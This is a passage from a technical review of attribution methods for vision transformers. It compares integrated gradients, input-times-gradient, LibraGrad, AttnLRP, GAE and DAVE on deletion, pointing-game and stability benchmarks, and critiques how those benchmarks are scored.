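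The test does not include integrated gradients or a random patch order. A random order should have a gap near zero, so leaving it out does little harm. Omitting integrated gradients matters more, because summing its attributions over each patch would allow a fair comparison with the other methods.

Su and Luo also varied a setting that softens the attention weights. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved the deletion gap on VOC from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap with the object's outline from 0.370 to 0.206. They kept 2, which gave the better outline. Deletion and segmentation scores can therefore rank two versions of the same method differently, and tuning for one may worsen the other.

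### The case for querying the model

The main defence of deletion is that it changes the image and observes how the model responds. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that any claim about what a model relies on needs this kind of test, not just a plausible heatmap. Retraining after deletion, as ROAR does, no longer tests the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion measures one particular model, whereas ROAR measures a series of new ones and so gives more information about which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the maps.

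The artificial example in "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" supports deletion without retraining more than the paper acknowledges. The example has 16 features, of which only four contain information about the label, and all 16 share a random disturbance. The paper ranks the 12 uninformative features first, which it treats as the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy holds until those 12 are gone. Without it, accuracy falls quickly, and the paper counts this as a failure of ordinary deletion. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The trained model then depends on the 12 features, and deletion correctly detects this. The retrained models keep their accuracy because they can cancel the disturbance using the four remaining features alone.

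Deletion without retraining is therefore the more relevant test for someone who wants to explain a particular ViT. It measures how the model responds to a photograph with parts removed, and inferring from this how the model treats the intact photograph is safest when little is removed. SaCo removes one group of pixels at a time, so with ten groups, 90 percent of the photograph stays intact, whereas the later part of a cumulative curve describes images that are mostly filler.

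A deletion score is also easier to interpret when its lower and upper limits are known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends using a random order for the lower limit and a brute-force search for the best-scoring order for the upper limit. Gu and colleagues use such searches as explanation methods. They divide a photograph into 64 regions and repeatedly add the region that raises the model's output most, which takes about 4,000 forward passes. These searches beat the gradient methods by a wide margin in their comparison, but they optimise nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so the result is weak evidence about how good the gradient maps are as explanations. Improving the score for adding regions can even worsen the deletion score. On a convolutional network, a better starting point for the search raised the score for adding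 regions from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072, where lower is better.

The same search over single pixels would need more than a billion forward passes for each 50,176-pixel photograph, so nobody knows how far integrated gradients falls short of the best possible pixel ranking.

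## Repairing the gradient and scoring it again, 2024 to 2025

Ali and colleagues did not test their repaired gradient on a standard vision transformer. Achtibat and colleagues did, and scored it by deleting single pixels. In a 2025 paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Mehri and colleagues extended the repair to every type of layer that distorts input-times-gradient. They called their version LibraGrad and scored it by removing whole patches. They compared 14 attribution methods, running eight of them both with and without LibraGrad.

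### FullGrad and a second kind of completeness

LibraGrad builds on FullGrad, a 2019 method that gives attributions to a network's biases as well as to its inputs. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at (3, 1), where the total of input-times-gradient is too high by 1, FullGrad treats the bias of −1 as one more input. The score rises one for one with the bias, so the bias gets −1 and the total comes to the correct 1. In general,

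$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if this equation holds. They prove that it holds for any function that, near the input, is linear plus a constant. Composing or adding such functions preserves this property, so one can check a network one layer type at a time. Convolutions, average pooling, ReLU, residual connections and test-time batch normalisation have the property. Attention, LayerNorm, GELU and layers that multiply two branches do not, mostly because they contain products and quotients.

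*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that FullGrad's attributions add up to the score itself, whereas those of integrated gradients add up to the change in score from a reference image. The difference matters for the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where the score is 1 and the slope is 0. FullGrad assigns the whole score to the leading constant 1 and nothing to $x$, while integrated gradients from zero assigns 1 to $x$.

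A function can be FullGrad-complete and still saturate. Mehri and colleagues think FullGrad-completeness explains why gradient methods worked well on convolutional networks. I doubt it explains much, because those networks had this property and their maps were still noisy and saturated.

Biases belong to layers, not pixels, so drawing a FullGrad map requires further choices. In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a feature map, so its contributions form a small image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* combines these images into one map and stresses that the map is only approximate, even though the underlying sum is exact. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* adds that the software omits the biases of fully connected layers and must enlarge the maps of smaller layers.

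For most of their tests, Mehri and colleagues use a variant called FullGrad+, which adds up the input-times-gradient maps of every layer instead of only the first. In a FullGrad-complete network, each layer's map together with the biases above it accounts for the whole score, so FullGrad+ counts the score many times. It therefore doesn't satisfy completeness even after the repair, though this doesn't affect how well it ranks patches.

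### The changes to the backward pass

For a product of two FullGrad-complete factors, the attributions add up to twice the output. LibraGrad can correct this in two ways. It can multiply the gradients into the two factors by weights that add up to one, such as ½ and ½, or it can hold one factor constant and send the whole gradient through the other. Weighting keeps information about both factors, but it works only if both are FullGrad-complete. If only one is, LibraGrad has to hold the other constant.

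| Operation | Change in the backward pass | Earlier rule with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention weights held constant | Conservative LRP |
| LayerNorm | Denominator held constant | Conservative LRP and AttnLRP |
| GELU and SiLU | Gate held constant | AttnLRP |
| SwiGLU | Gradient into each branch halved | AttnLRP's rule for products |

SiLU resembles GELU but uses a sigmoid as its gate. At an input of 1, it outputs 0.731, but ordinary input-times-gradient gives an attribution of 0.928. Holding the gate constant makes the attribution equal the output. SwiGLU, which some newer transformers use in their MLPs, multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches. Input-times-gradient counts this product once for each branch, so halving the gradients removes the double counting.

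Every rule in the table has a precedent. Mehri and colleagues add a single condition that the rules must meet, biases included, and observe that the repaired gradient can be used in any gradient-based method, including GAE and Grad-CAM. Like conservative LRP, the changes don't alter the model's predictions or add computation, but they also give no credit to a patch that affects the score only by drawing attention away from other patches.

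### Why integrated gradients is not the same repair

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on a transformer already, so it might seem to need no repair. The trouble is in computing it. Take a LayerNorm on its own, a token with a variance of 1, the usual constant of 0.000001 in the denominator, and a path that starts from an all-zero token. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the output is

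$$y(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,(x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 10^{-6}}}.$$

The output reaches 71 percent of its final value at $\alpha = 0.001$, 95 percent at 0.003 and 99.5 percent at 0.01. After that, the denominator grows almost exactly as fast as the numerator, so the output hardly changes. With 50 equal steps, each step is 0.02 wide, so nearly the whole rise happens in the first half of the first step.

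Relative to the final output, the slope is 1,000 at the start of the path, 0.99 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.12 at $\alpha = 0.02$. The result therefore depends on where in each step the software measures the slope:

| Where the software measures the slope | Steps | Share of the true change recovered |
|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 50 | 0.3% |
| Middle of each step | 50 | 2% |
| Start of each step | 50 | 2,000% |
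| Middle of each step | 1,000 | 99% |

In Proposition 5, Mehri and colleagues prove a general version of the first row. For a LayerNorm and a path from zero, with any fixed number of steps, the computed attributions shrink to zero as the constant in the denominator does. This happens because LayerNorm makes input-times-gradient add up to almost zero at every point the software evaluates, so the average does too. The exact integral doesn't shrink, so the proposition is about the approximation, not integrated gradients itself. Real software also keeps the constant fixed, and a user can add steps.

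The problem is milder in a real ViT than in the isolated layer, because an all-zero image doesn't produce all-zero patch tokens. Each token still contains the patch layer's bias and its position embedding. If these have a tenth of the spread of the patch's content and are uncorrelated with it, LayerNorm's output changes mostly over the first three tenths of the path, and 50 midpoint steps recover the change to within 1 percent. The collapse would return if the software started from all-zero tokens instead of an all-zero image, since that removes the position embeddings too.

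A whole transformer chains many LayerNorms together, so the size of the error in practice has to be measured. Mehri and colleagues computed the completeness error on 100 ImageNet photographs. This error is the absolute difference between the sum of the attributions and the value it should equal. That value is the logit of the predicted class or, for integrated gradients, the change in that logit from the zero reference.

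| Method | Average error over seven models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 8.3 | 1.3 and 13.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 | 4.0 and 8.5 |
| FullGrad | 11.0 | 6.7 and 19.8 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 2.2 and 38.2 |
| Conservative LRP | 216.1 | 7.8 and 1,233.1 |
| Repaired FullGrad | 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

Repaired FullGrad scores zero by construction, and Mehri and colleagues present this result as a check on their code. Adding the biases to an unrepaired gradient made the total worse on average, at 11.0 with them and 8.3 without.

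An error of 6.2 is large for a method valued for its completeness. Raising one logit by that much multiplies the odds of its class by about 500. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check the total and take more steps if it was off. By that standard, 50 steps were too few for these models, and the scores below come from an approximation that had not converged. More steps might improve the scores, though a correct total does not guarantee a good ranking.

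### Scores when whole patches disappear

For the deletion test, Mehri and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from each dataset. They deleted the patches ranked most important first and tracked how often the model kept its original prediction. They subtracted the area under that curve from 100, so a higher score is better.

Where the model allows it, patches are removed by leaving their tokens out of the input instead of painting over them, and the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings. This avoids having to choose a fill colour, which matters because painting a black patch black leaves it unchanged. It also avoids scattered holes in the image, though a model trained only on complete photographs may still react oddly to a handful of patches.

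The segmentation test measured average precision on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which has object outlines for 919 classes. A random map scores about 38, roughly the percentage of the picture that the objects cover.

One of the seven transformers, SigLIP, has no class token, so rollout and GAE have no score for it and their published averages cover only the other six. The table gives the published averages for the methods that ran on all seven, next to averages recomputed over those six.

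| Method | Deletion, seven models | Deletion, six models | Segmentation, seven models | Segmentation, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 24.2 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| Input-times-gradient | 30.7 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 40.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Rollout | – | 31.3 | – | 42.6 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 42.0 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| GAE | – | 48.7 | – | 56.4 |
| Repaired input-times-gradient | 45.1 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
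| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 40.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Repaired FullGrad+ | 64.2 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

Because some cells are missing, two comparisons reverse when the averages include only the six shared models. Integrated gradients beats rollout on deletion in the published averages, 32.1 to 31.3, but loses on the shared models, 30.1 to 31.3. GAE's published lead over repaired input-times-gradient on segmentation, 56.4 to 54.8, becomes a slight deficit on the shared models.

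On deletion, both original methods score only 5 or 6 points above a random order, while GAE scores more than 24 points above it. The patches are the same size for every method here, so the speckle of pixel maps can't explain the gap. Integrated gradients beats input-times-gradient on five of the seven models, but never by more than 3.2 points, and it takes 50 times as much gradient computation.

The repair raises input-times-gradient's score on all seven models, with gains ranging from 6.6 points on ViT-L to 31.8 on EVA2-S, which uses SwiGLU. The ranking of methods also depends heavily on the model, so a paper that tested only one model could have reached almost any ranking of GAE, AttnLRP and repaired input-times-gradient. GAE beats repaired input-times-gradient by 64.6 to 47.7 on DeiT3-H but loses to it by 40.7 to 64.1 on EVA2-S. AttnLRP scores 63.5 on EVA2-S but only 21.8 on FlexiViT-L,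 where a random order scores 19.2.

Least-first deletion ranks the methods similarly, except at the top. On the six shared models, repaired input-times-gradient scores 83.9 and GAE 82.6, while the two original methods score about 77 and a random order 76.

### The results on ViT-B

Mehri and colleagues ran the deletion test on ViT-B with four datasets, including ImageNet-Hard (difficult photographs from several sources), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (pictures of cats and dogs).

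| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | MURA | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Input-times-gradient | 34.4 | 67.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 66.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | 35.4 | 62.2 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Conservative LRP | 33.3 | 64.1 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 70.8 | 22.8 | 30.3 |
| GAE | 58.2 | 81.3 | 30.0 | 44.1 |
| Repaired input-times-gradient | 38.6 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 23.5 |

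The repair helps much less here than in the seven-model averages, and on the X-rays it lowers the score from 25.5 to 21.6. It also lowers the segmentation score, from 44.8 to 44.4 on ViT-B and from 48.5 to 46.0 on the smaller ViT-S. Integrated gradients beats the repaired method on both models, scoring 47.5 and 51.7. Mehri and colleagues call LibraGrad's improvement universal, which is true of the averages but not of every model and dataset.

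These results are hard to reconcile with those of Achtibat and colleagues. On their ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored more than twice as high as GAE, while here GAE leads by about 20 points. Achtibat and colleagues deleted pixels and tracked the logit, which may explain part of the reversal. The methods' settings may explain more, since much of AttnLRP's earlier score came from a tuned γ-rule and Mehri and colleagues ran all the comparison methods themselves.

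The conservative LRP result raises the same suspicion. ViT-B has no SwiGLU, so under the published rules, repaired input-times-gradient should differ from the basic form of conservative LRP only at GELU. Yet conservative LRP scores 5 points lower than repaired input-times-gradient, and lower even than the unrepaired gradient. Achtibat and colleagues found instead that conservative LRP scored three times as high as input-times-gradient on ViT-B/16. The two groups' implementations probably differ in more than the rules.

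### Integrated gradients as a rival repair

Path averaging can also be added to any gradient method. Mehri and colleagues tested eight methods on ViT-L, adding either the path average or LibraGrad to each. With maps for the predicted class, the path average lowered the most-first deletion score of six methods. GAE's score fell from 51.8 to 43.6 with the path average and rose to 55.4 with LibraGrad. Yuan and colleagues had found in 2021 that a path average helped their attention-based method, so the benefit evidently doesn't extend to every method.

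The comparison looks different with maps for the true class:

| Most-first deletion on ViT-L | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.9 | 46.3 |
| Repaired input-times-gradient | 40.5 | 45.9 |

With the true class (right-hand column), integrated gradients averages 41.3 over all seven models, compared with 36.7 for input-times-gradient and 49.7 for the repaired version. Its lead over input-times-gradient grows from 1.4 points to 4.6.

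This jump is oddly large. When the model classifies a photograph correctly, the predicted class is the true class, so both versions of the test should use the same map. The difference can only come from misclassified photographs, which add 5 to 7 points for the other rows but 10 for integrated gradients. One possible cause is that the software picks the predicted class again for every image along the path, and the model may classify the fainter images differently. This is a guess, but the path-averaged versions of GAE and FullGrad+ show a similar jump. Until someone checks, the true-class scores are probably fairer to integrated gradients.

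### Which repairs matter

To find out which changes matter, Mehri and colleagues removed them one at a time from repaired FullGrad+ on EVA2-S:

| Version | Most-first deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the attention repair | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Without either of these | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 71.6 | 79.3 |
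| Without the SwiGLU repair | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Without the biases | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

They conclude that the LayerNorm repair matters most. This is clearly right for deletion, and it agrees with what Ali and colleagues found on text. For segmentation, however, the LayerNorm, attention and SwiGLU repairs matter about equally.

The repairs also interact. Leaving out the LayerNorm repair alone gives 49.9 on deletion, but leaving out the attention repair as well brings the score back up to 61.2. Repairing only the attention layers could therefore make a model's maps worse. These results all come from the model on which the repair helped input-times-gradient most, and ViT-B and ViT-L have no SwiGLU layers to repair.

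FullGrad-completeness requires the biases, but the row without them scores only 0.2 points lower. Across methods, a small completeness error also does not reliably predict a good ranking. AttnLRP and conservative LRP have larger errors than integrated gradients but higher average deletion scores. The repair seems to help mostly because it stops certain layers from cancelling or inflating the signal, rather than because the attributions sum to the correct total.

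Even a repaired gradient gives a fairly weak map at the input. Repaired input-times-gradient averages 45.1 on deletion, compared with 64.2 for repaired FullGrad+, which uses the same gradient but adds up the maps of all layers. If biases matter as little on the other models as on EVA2-S, nearly all of the 19-point difference comes from the later layers' maps. This fits the evidence from the γ-rule that much of the remaining noise enters as the gradient passes down through the linear layers, which LibraGrad leaves unchanged.

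## Localisation and stability of pixel-level maps, 2025 to 2026

Mehri and colleagues deleted whole patches, which doesn't test where a map puts its attribution within a patch. Two papers from 2026 scored integrated gradients and input-times-gradient on vision transformers at full pixel resolution by measuring how much of the attribution falls on the correct object. One of them also measured how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly.

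### Pointing games and their chance levels

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game for convolutional networks. It takes the pixel with the highest attribution for a class and counts a hit if that pixel lies on an object of that class. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues added a margin of 15 pixels around each object to make the test fairer to methods with very coarse maps. They also blurred the gradient maps slightly, which raised the maps' scores a little.

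These scores are easy to overrate without a chance level for comparison. Always pointing at the centre of the picture, which ignores both the photograph's content and the network, scored 69.5 percent on VOC photographs, where objects tend to be large and central, and 27.7 percent on the more crowded COCO photographs. The plain gradient of VGG16 scored 76.0 percent on VOC, only 6.5 points more than pointing at the centre.

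The energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of its peak. Let $M^+$ be the map with its negative values set to zero and $B$ the box around the object. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in B} M^+_p}{\sum_{p} M^+_p}.$$

The chance level is the score of a uniform map, which equals the fraction of the image inside the bounding box. Using the object's outline instead of the box lowers this level.

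For the grid pointing game, researchers join four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two collage. They compute a map for each class and measure the share of its positive attribution that falls in that class's quarter. The score expected by chance is 25 percent. Attribution to the background in the correct quarter also counts, so the game tests whether a method can tell classes apart more than whether it can trace an object.

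### Splitting the gradient in two

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, reach almost the same fix as LibraGrad by a different argument. They write each layer of a vision transformer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear transformation that depends on the input and $B$ is a constant. $L(X)$ includes the factors that LibraGrad holds constant, such as the attention weights and GELU's gate.

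The product rule splits the layer's response to a small change $H$ into two terms:

$$DF(X)[H] = \underbrace{L(X)H}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(DL(X)[H]\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

The first term is what the layer does to its input, and the second is how that behaviour would shift if the input changed. For GELU at an input of 1, the slope of 1.08 is the sum of 0.84 from the gate and 0.24 from the change in the gate.

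The variation term can be large and erratic even when the effective transformation is steady. For example, if $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the effective transformation stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but at inputs near 1 the variation term swings between about −10 and 10 and dominates the gradient. Wróbel and colleagues drop the variation term by blocking the gradient through $L$. On ViT-B, multiplying the remaining term by the image should give the same map as LibraGrad's repaired input-times-gradient.

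That map still has a visible patch grid, because every patch enters the model through the same matrix. DAVE removes it by moving the photograph relative to the grid. It rotates the photograph by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and flips it half the time. For each altered copy, it computes the effective transformation $W$ and then undoes the movement:

$$\text{DAVE}(x) = x \odot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau_t^{-1}\Big(W\big(\tau_t(x+\varepsilon_t)\big)\Big), \qquad T = 50.$$

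Here $\tau_t$ is the movement and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Undoing the movements lines up the zebra's stripes across the 50 copies but not the patch grids, so the grids average out.

The noise is stronger than the formula suggests. For ordinary models, Wróbel and colleagues also fade each copy of the photograph by a random amount as they add noise. At the extreme, the copy has half its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, about 20 percent of the range of rescaled pixel values. Like SmoothGrad, DAVE therefore describes how the model treats degraded copies of the photograph. It then multiplies the result by the clean photograph, and the paper has no weight-randomisation test to show how much of the map's sharpness comes from that step.

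### Grid and energy scores

Wróbel and colleagues tested seven methods on four transformers of the same size. DeiT-III-B comes from a later training recipe, and DINO-B learned its features without labels before they trained a linear classifier on top. The scores are percentages:

| Method | Map computed on | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-III-B | Grid, DINO-B | Energy, ViT-B | Energy, DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
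| Input-times-gradient | pixels | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | pixels | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| SmoothGrad | pixels | 34.3 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| LeGrad | patches | 47.7 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Chefer relevance | patches | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| AttnLRP | pixels | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| DAVE | pixels | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 83.4 |

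The paper defines the grid score in two ways. In the main text, it is a test of whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls in the right place, while in appendix B it is the share of positive attribution described above. The reported numbers fit the appendix definition. A hit rate over 500 collages of four photographs each would be a multiple of 0.05 points, but the unrounded score of input-times-gradient is 32.67.

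Integrated gradients scores higher than input-times-gradient on all four models and in both games, but by at most 7.2 points. Both methods score above the grid's chance level of 25 percent. On ViT-B and DeiT-III-B, they score well below AttnLRP and Chefer relevance, but on DINO-B, AttnLRP scores only slightly higher than integrated gradients.

The energy columns are harder to interpret because Wróbel and colleagues don't report a chance level. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, boxes around ImageNet objects cover 59 percent of the picture on average. If the boxes used by Wróbel and colleagues are similar in size, both gradient methods score at or below chance on ViT-B.

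*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, also uses gradients of attention weights. It applies the classifier to each layer's tokens and takes the gradient of the resulting score with respect to that layer's attention weights. It then sets negative gradients to zero and averages over heads, tokens and layers. LeGrad uses these gradients alone, whereas GAE multiplies them by the attention weights. The paper's own tables don't include integrated gradients or input-times-gradient. In the table above, LeGrad beats both on the first two models and loses to both in the grid game on DINO-B.

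The table has no row for the effective transformation without averaging, so it doesn't show which step accounts for DAVE's score. A second experiment, on B-cos transformers, helps answer this. These networks are designed to make their effective transformation easy to interpret, and their built-in explanation is that transformation multiplied by the image.

| Grid score | B-cos transformer | With convolutional first layers |
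|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| DAVE | 84.0 | 88.4 |

Dropping the variation term accounts for 24 to 32 points, and the averaging accounts for another 1 to 4. The averaging helps more on the model without convolutional first layers, as expected if it works by removing the patch grid. The split between the two may differ on ordinary transformers, because their effective transformation was never trained to be readable.

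Wróbel and colleagues also deleted pixels in order from least to most important, and DAVE kept the probability of the target class highest for longest on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B. They plot the curves but do not give the areas under them. They report only this removal order, which probably penalises speckled maps because the deleted pixels leave holes scattered across the image. Their stated procedure sets negative attributions to zero for every measure. If the software does this before ranking, all the negative pixels in a signed map tie for last place, and the early part of the map's curve reflects an arbitrary order.

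### Thirteen methods on eight models

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight models. One model is the convolutional ResNet-50 and another is ViT-B/16. The other six are newer designs that restrict attention to windows, replace its softmax or mix in convolutions. Their pointing game uses boxes, without Zhang and colleagues' margin. Their energy game uses exact outlines. These are some of the results for the two most familiar models:

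| Method | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Energy, ResNet-50 | Energy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |
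| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |

On ViT-B/16, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient score barely better than a random point. With 1,000 photographs, a score of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a lead of 0.03 over an estimated chance level is weak evidence of any localisation. On ResNet-50, both methods score clearly above chance.

The drop occurs in only some transformers. Integrated gradients scores between 0.62 and 0.66 on ViT-B/16 and three of the newer models, but 0.90 on MobileViT and both sizes of EfficientViT, all of which contain many convolutions. Input-times-gradient scores 0.88 on MobileViT but only 0.64 on the larger EfficientViT, so averaging gradients along the path raises the score on that model by 0.26.

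Input-times-gradient does slightly better on the energy game. It places 31 percent of its attribution on objects that cover 18 percent of the picture, so an object pixel gets about twice as much as a background pixel. On ResNet-50 the ratio is about 3.6. The table includes the other standard gradient methods but omits integrated gradients without explanation.

However, the chance level of 0.18 needs checking. Random maps scored about 38 percent in Mehri and colleagues' segmentation test on the same collection, which implies that the objects fill about twice as much of each picture. The two groups may have used different subsets or cropped the photographs differently. If the objects covered 38 percent of the pictures in this test too, input-times-gradient would score below chance.

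All 33 published pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT are an even number of hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.90. Scores from 50 photographs are always even in this way, while about half of scores from 1,000 would be odd. Some of these columns may therefore come from a smaller run than the paper states. The ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 columns don't show the pattern.

Grad-CAM came close to the bottom of Chefer and colleagues' tables but comes first on ViT-B/16 in Nishankar and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the two papers use the name for different methods. Nishankar and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the patch tokens instead of the attention maps.

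Nishankar and colleagues mainly conclude that rankings of methods on one architecture don't carry over to another. They ranked the methods by pointing score on each model and computed the rank correlation for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35 (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

The results are less discouraging for a plain ViT. Across the 11 methods that ran on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the published scores for the two models have a correlation of 0.48. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that fails on ViT-B/16. The score for integrated gradients fell far more than its rank, which went from a tie for seventh of 11 on ResNet-50, already in the lower half, to a tie for ninth on ViT-B/16.

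The benchmark also includes faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the output with the attribution of the removed pixels. This measure could not separate the methods. It used 20 random sets of 224 pixels for each photograph. With 20 sets, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies by about 0.23 from one photograph to the next, and Nishankar and colleagues observed a median spread of 0.234. Each set contained 224 of 50,176 pixels, or about one per patch, and removing so few probably changes the output too little for the measure to detect anything.

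### Stability under small changes

Max-Sensitivity measures how much a map can change when the photograph changes slightly. The software adds several small disturbances $\delta_k$ to the photograph, recomputes the map $M$ each time and keeps the largest difference:

$$\max_k \,\big\lVert M(x+\delta_k) - M(x) \big\rVert.$$

Many implementations divide this by a norm to put scores on a comparable scale. Lower scores are better, and there is no chance level. A method that returned the same central blob for every image would score a perfect 0 and also do well in the pointing game.

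Nishankar and colleagues used three disturbances per photograph:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 |
| Rollout | – | 0.09 |

Stability is the clearest advantage of integrated gradients over input-times-gradient in the benchmark. Integrated gradients is more stable on six of the eight models. The two methods are about equally stable on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 input-times-gradient is three times as sensitive as integrated gradients. Averaging along the path evidently smooths out much of the gradient's erratic behaviour, although the peak of the map still lands almost at random. Integrated gradients is also slower, taking 480 milliseconds per map compared with 22 for input-times-gradient.

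The averages can mislead because a few photographs can dominate them. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM++ on 100 photographs with ViT-B/16, the median was 2.0 but the mean was 18.1, because of extreme values as high as 523. Plain Grad-CAM had a mean of 1.94 in the main table and 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation. Nishankar and colleagues report no medians for integrated gradients or input-times-gradient.

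Stability is also a poor guide to whether a map is right, because a faithful map should change if the model relies on different features in two nearly identical photographs. Rollout is by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, yet its pointing score of 0.64 equals that of the two gradient methods. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the most stable maps for convolutional networks that label every pixel were not the most faithful under deletion.

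Wróbel and colleagues claim that DAVE produces stable maps, but they didn't measure Max-Sensitivity. Their direct evidence is a comparison of maps before and after a small rotation and shift. DAVE does well in this comparison partly because it averages over such movements.

### Coarse maps and lost signs

In the energy game on ViT-B, the two methods that work on patches score about 80, while every pixel method except DAVE scores between 55 and 61. Part of this gap could come from how the score is calculated. For example, a collage could have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel's attribution, plus a signal of 0.1 in the correct quarter. Setting negative values to zero would then give an average of 0.451 in that quarter and 0.399 elsewhere, for a grid score of 27 percent.

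Averaging the same map over each patch of 256 pixels before removing the negative values leaves the signal at 0.1 but shrinks the noise by a factor of 16. The grid score rises to 58 percent, even though the model and the method are unchanged. The pointing game has a similar bias, because the peak of a pixel map is the most extreme of 50,176 noisy values, while a patch map on ViT-B/16 has only 196 values.

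Coarseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score, though. AttnLRP assigns relevance to single pixels and reaches 0.83 in the pointing game, while rollout works on patches and scores near chance. Coarse maps are also at a disadvantage when the target is an exact outline. Grad-CAM's map on Swin-B, a window-based transformer, has 7 by 7 cells. It scored a perfect 1.00 against boxes, but only 0.51 of its attribution fell inside the outlines. Averaging integrated gradients within each patch and scoring the resulting map would test the effect of coarseness directly, but neither Wróbel and colleagues nor Nishankar and colleagues report such a test.

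The two groups also treat signs differently, with Wróbel and colleagues keeping only positive attributions and Nishankar and colleagues taking absolute values. Suppose a map puts +6 and −2 on the object, and +4 and −8 on the background. Keeping only the positive values gives an energy score of 6/10, or 60 percent. Taking absolute values gives 8/20, or 40 percent, because background evidence against the class now counts as attribution outside the object. With absolute values, the peak used in the pointing game may even be the strongest evidence against the class. The choice doesn't affect methods that never produce negative values, such as rollout.

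Nishankar and colleagues didn't rerun the benchmark with signs kept, so it isn't known how much removing them lowers the scores of integrated gradients and input-times-gradient. Removing the signs can't fully explain the low scores, because AttnLRP's maps are also signed and went through the same processing. Both methods are also far behind on ViT-B under the positive-only rule of Wróbel and colleagues.

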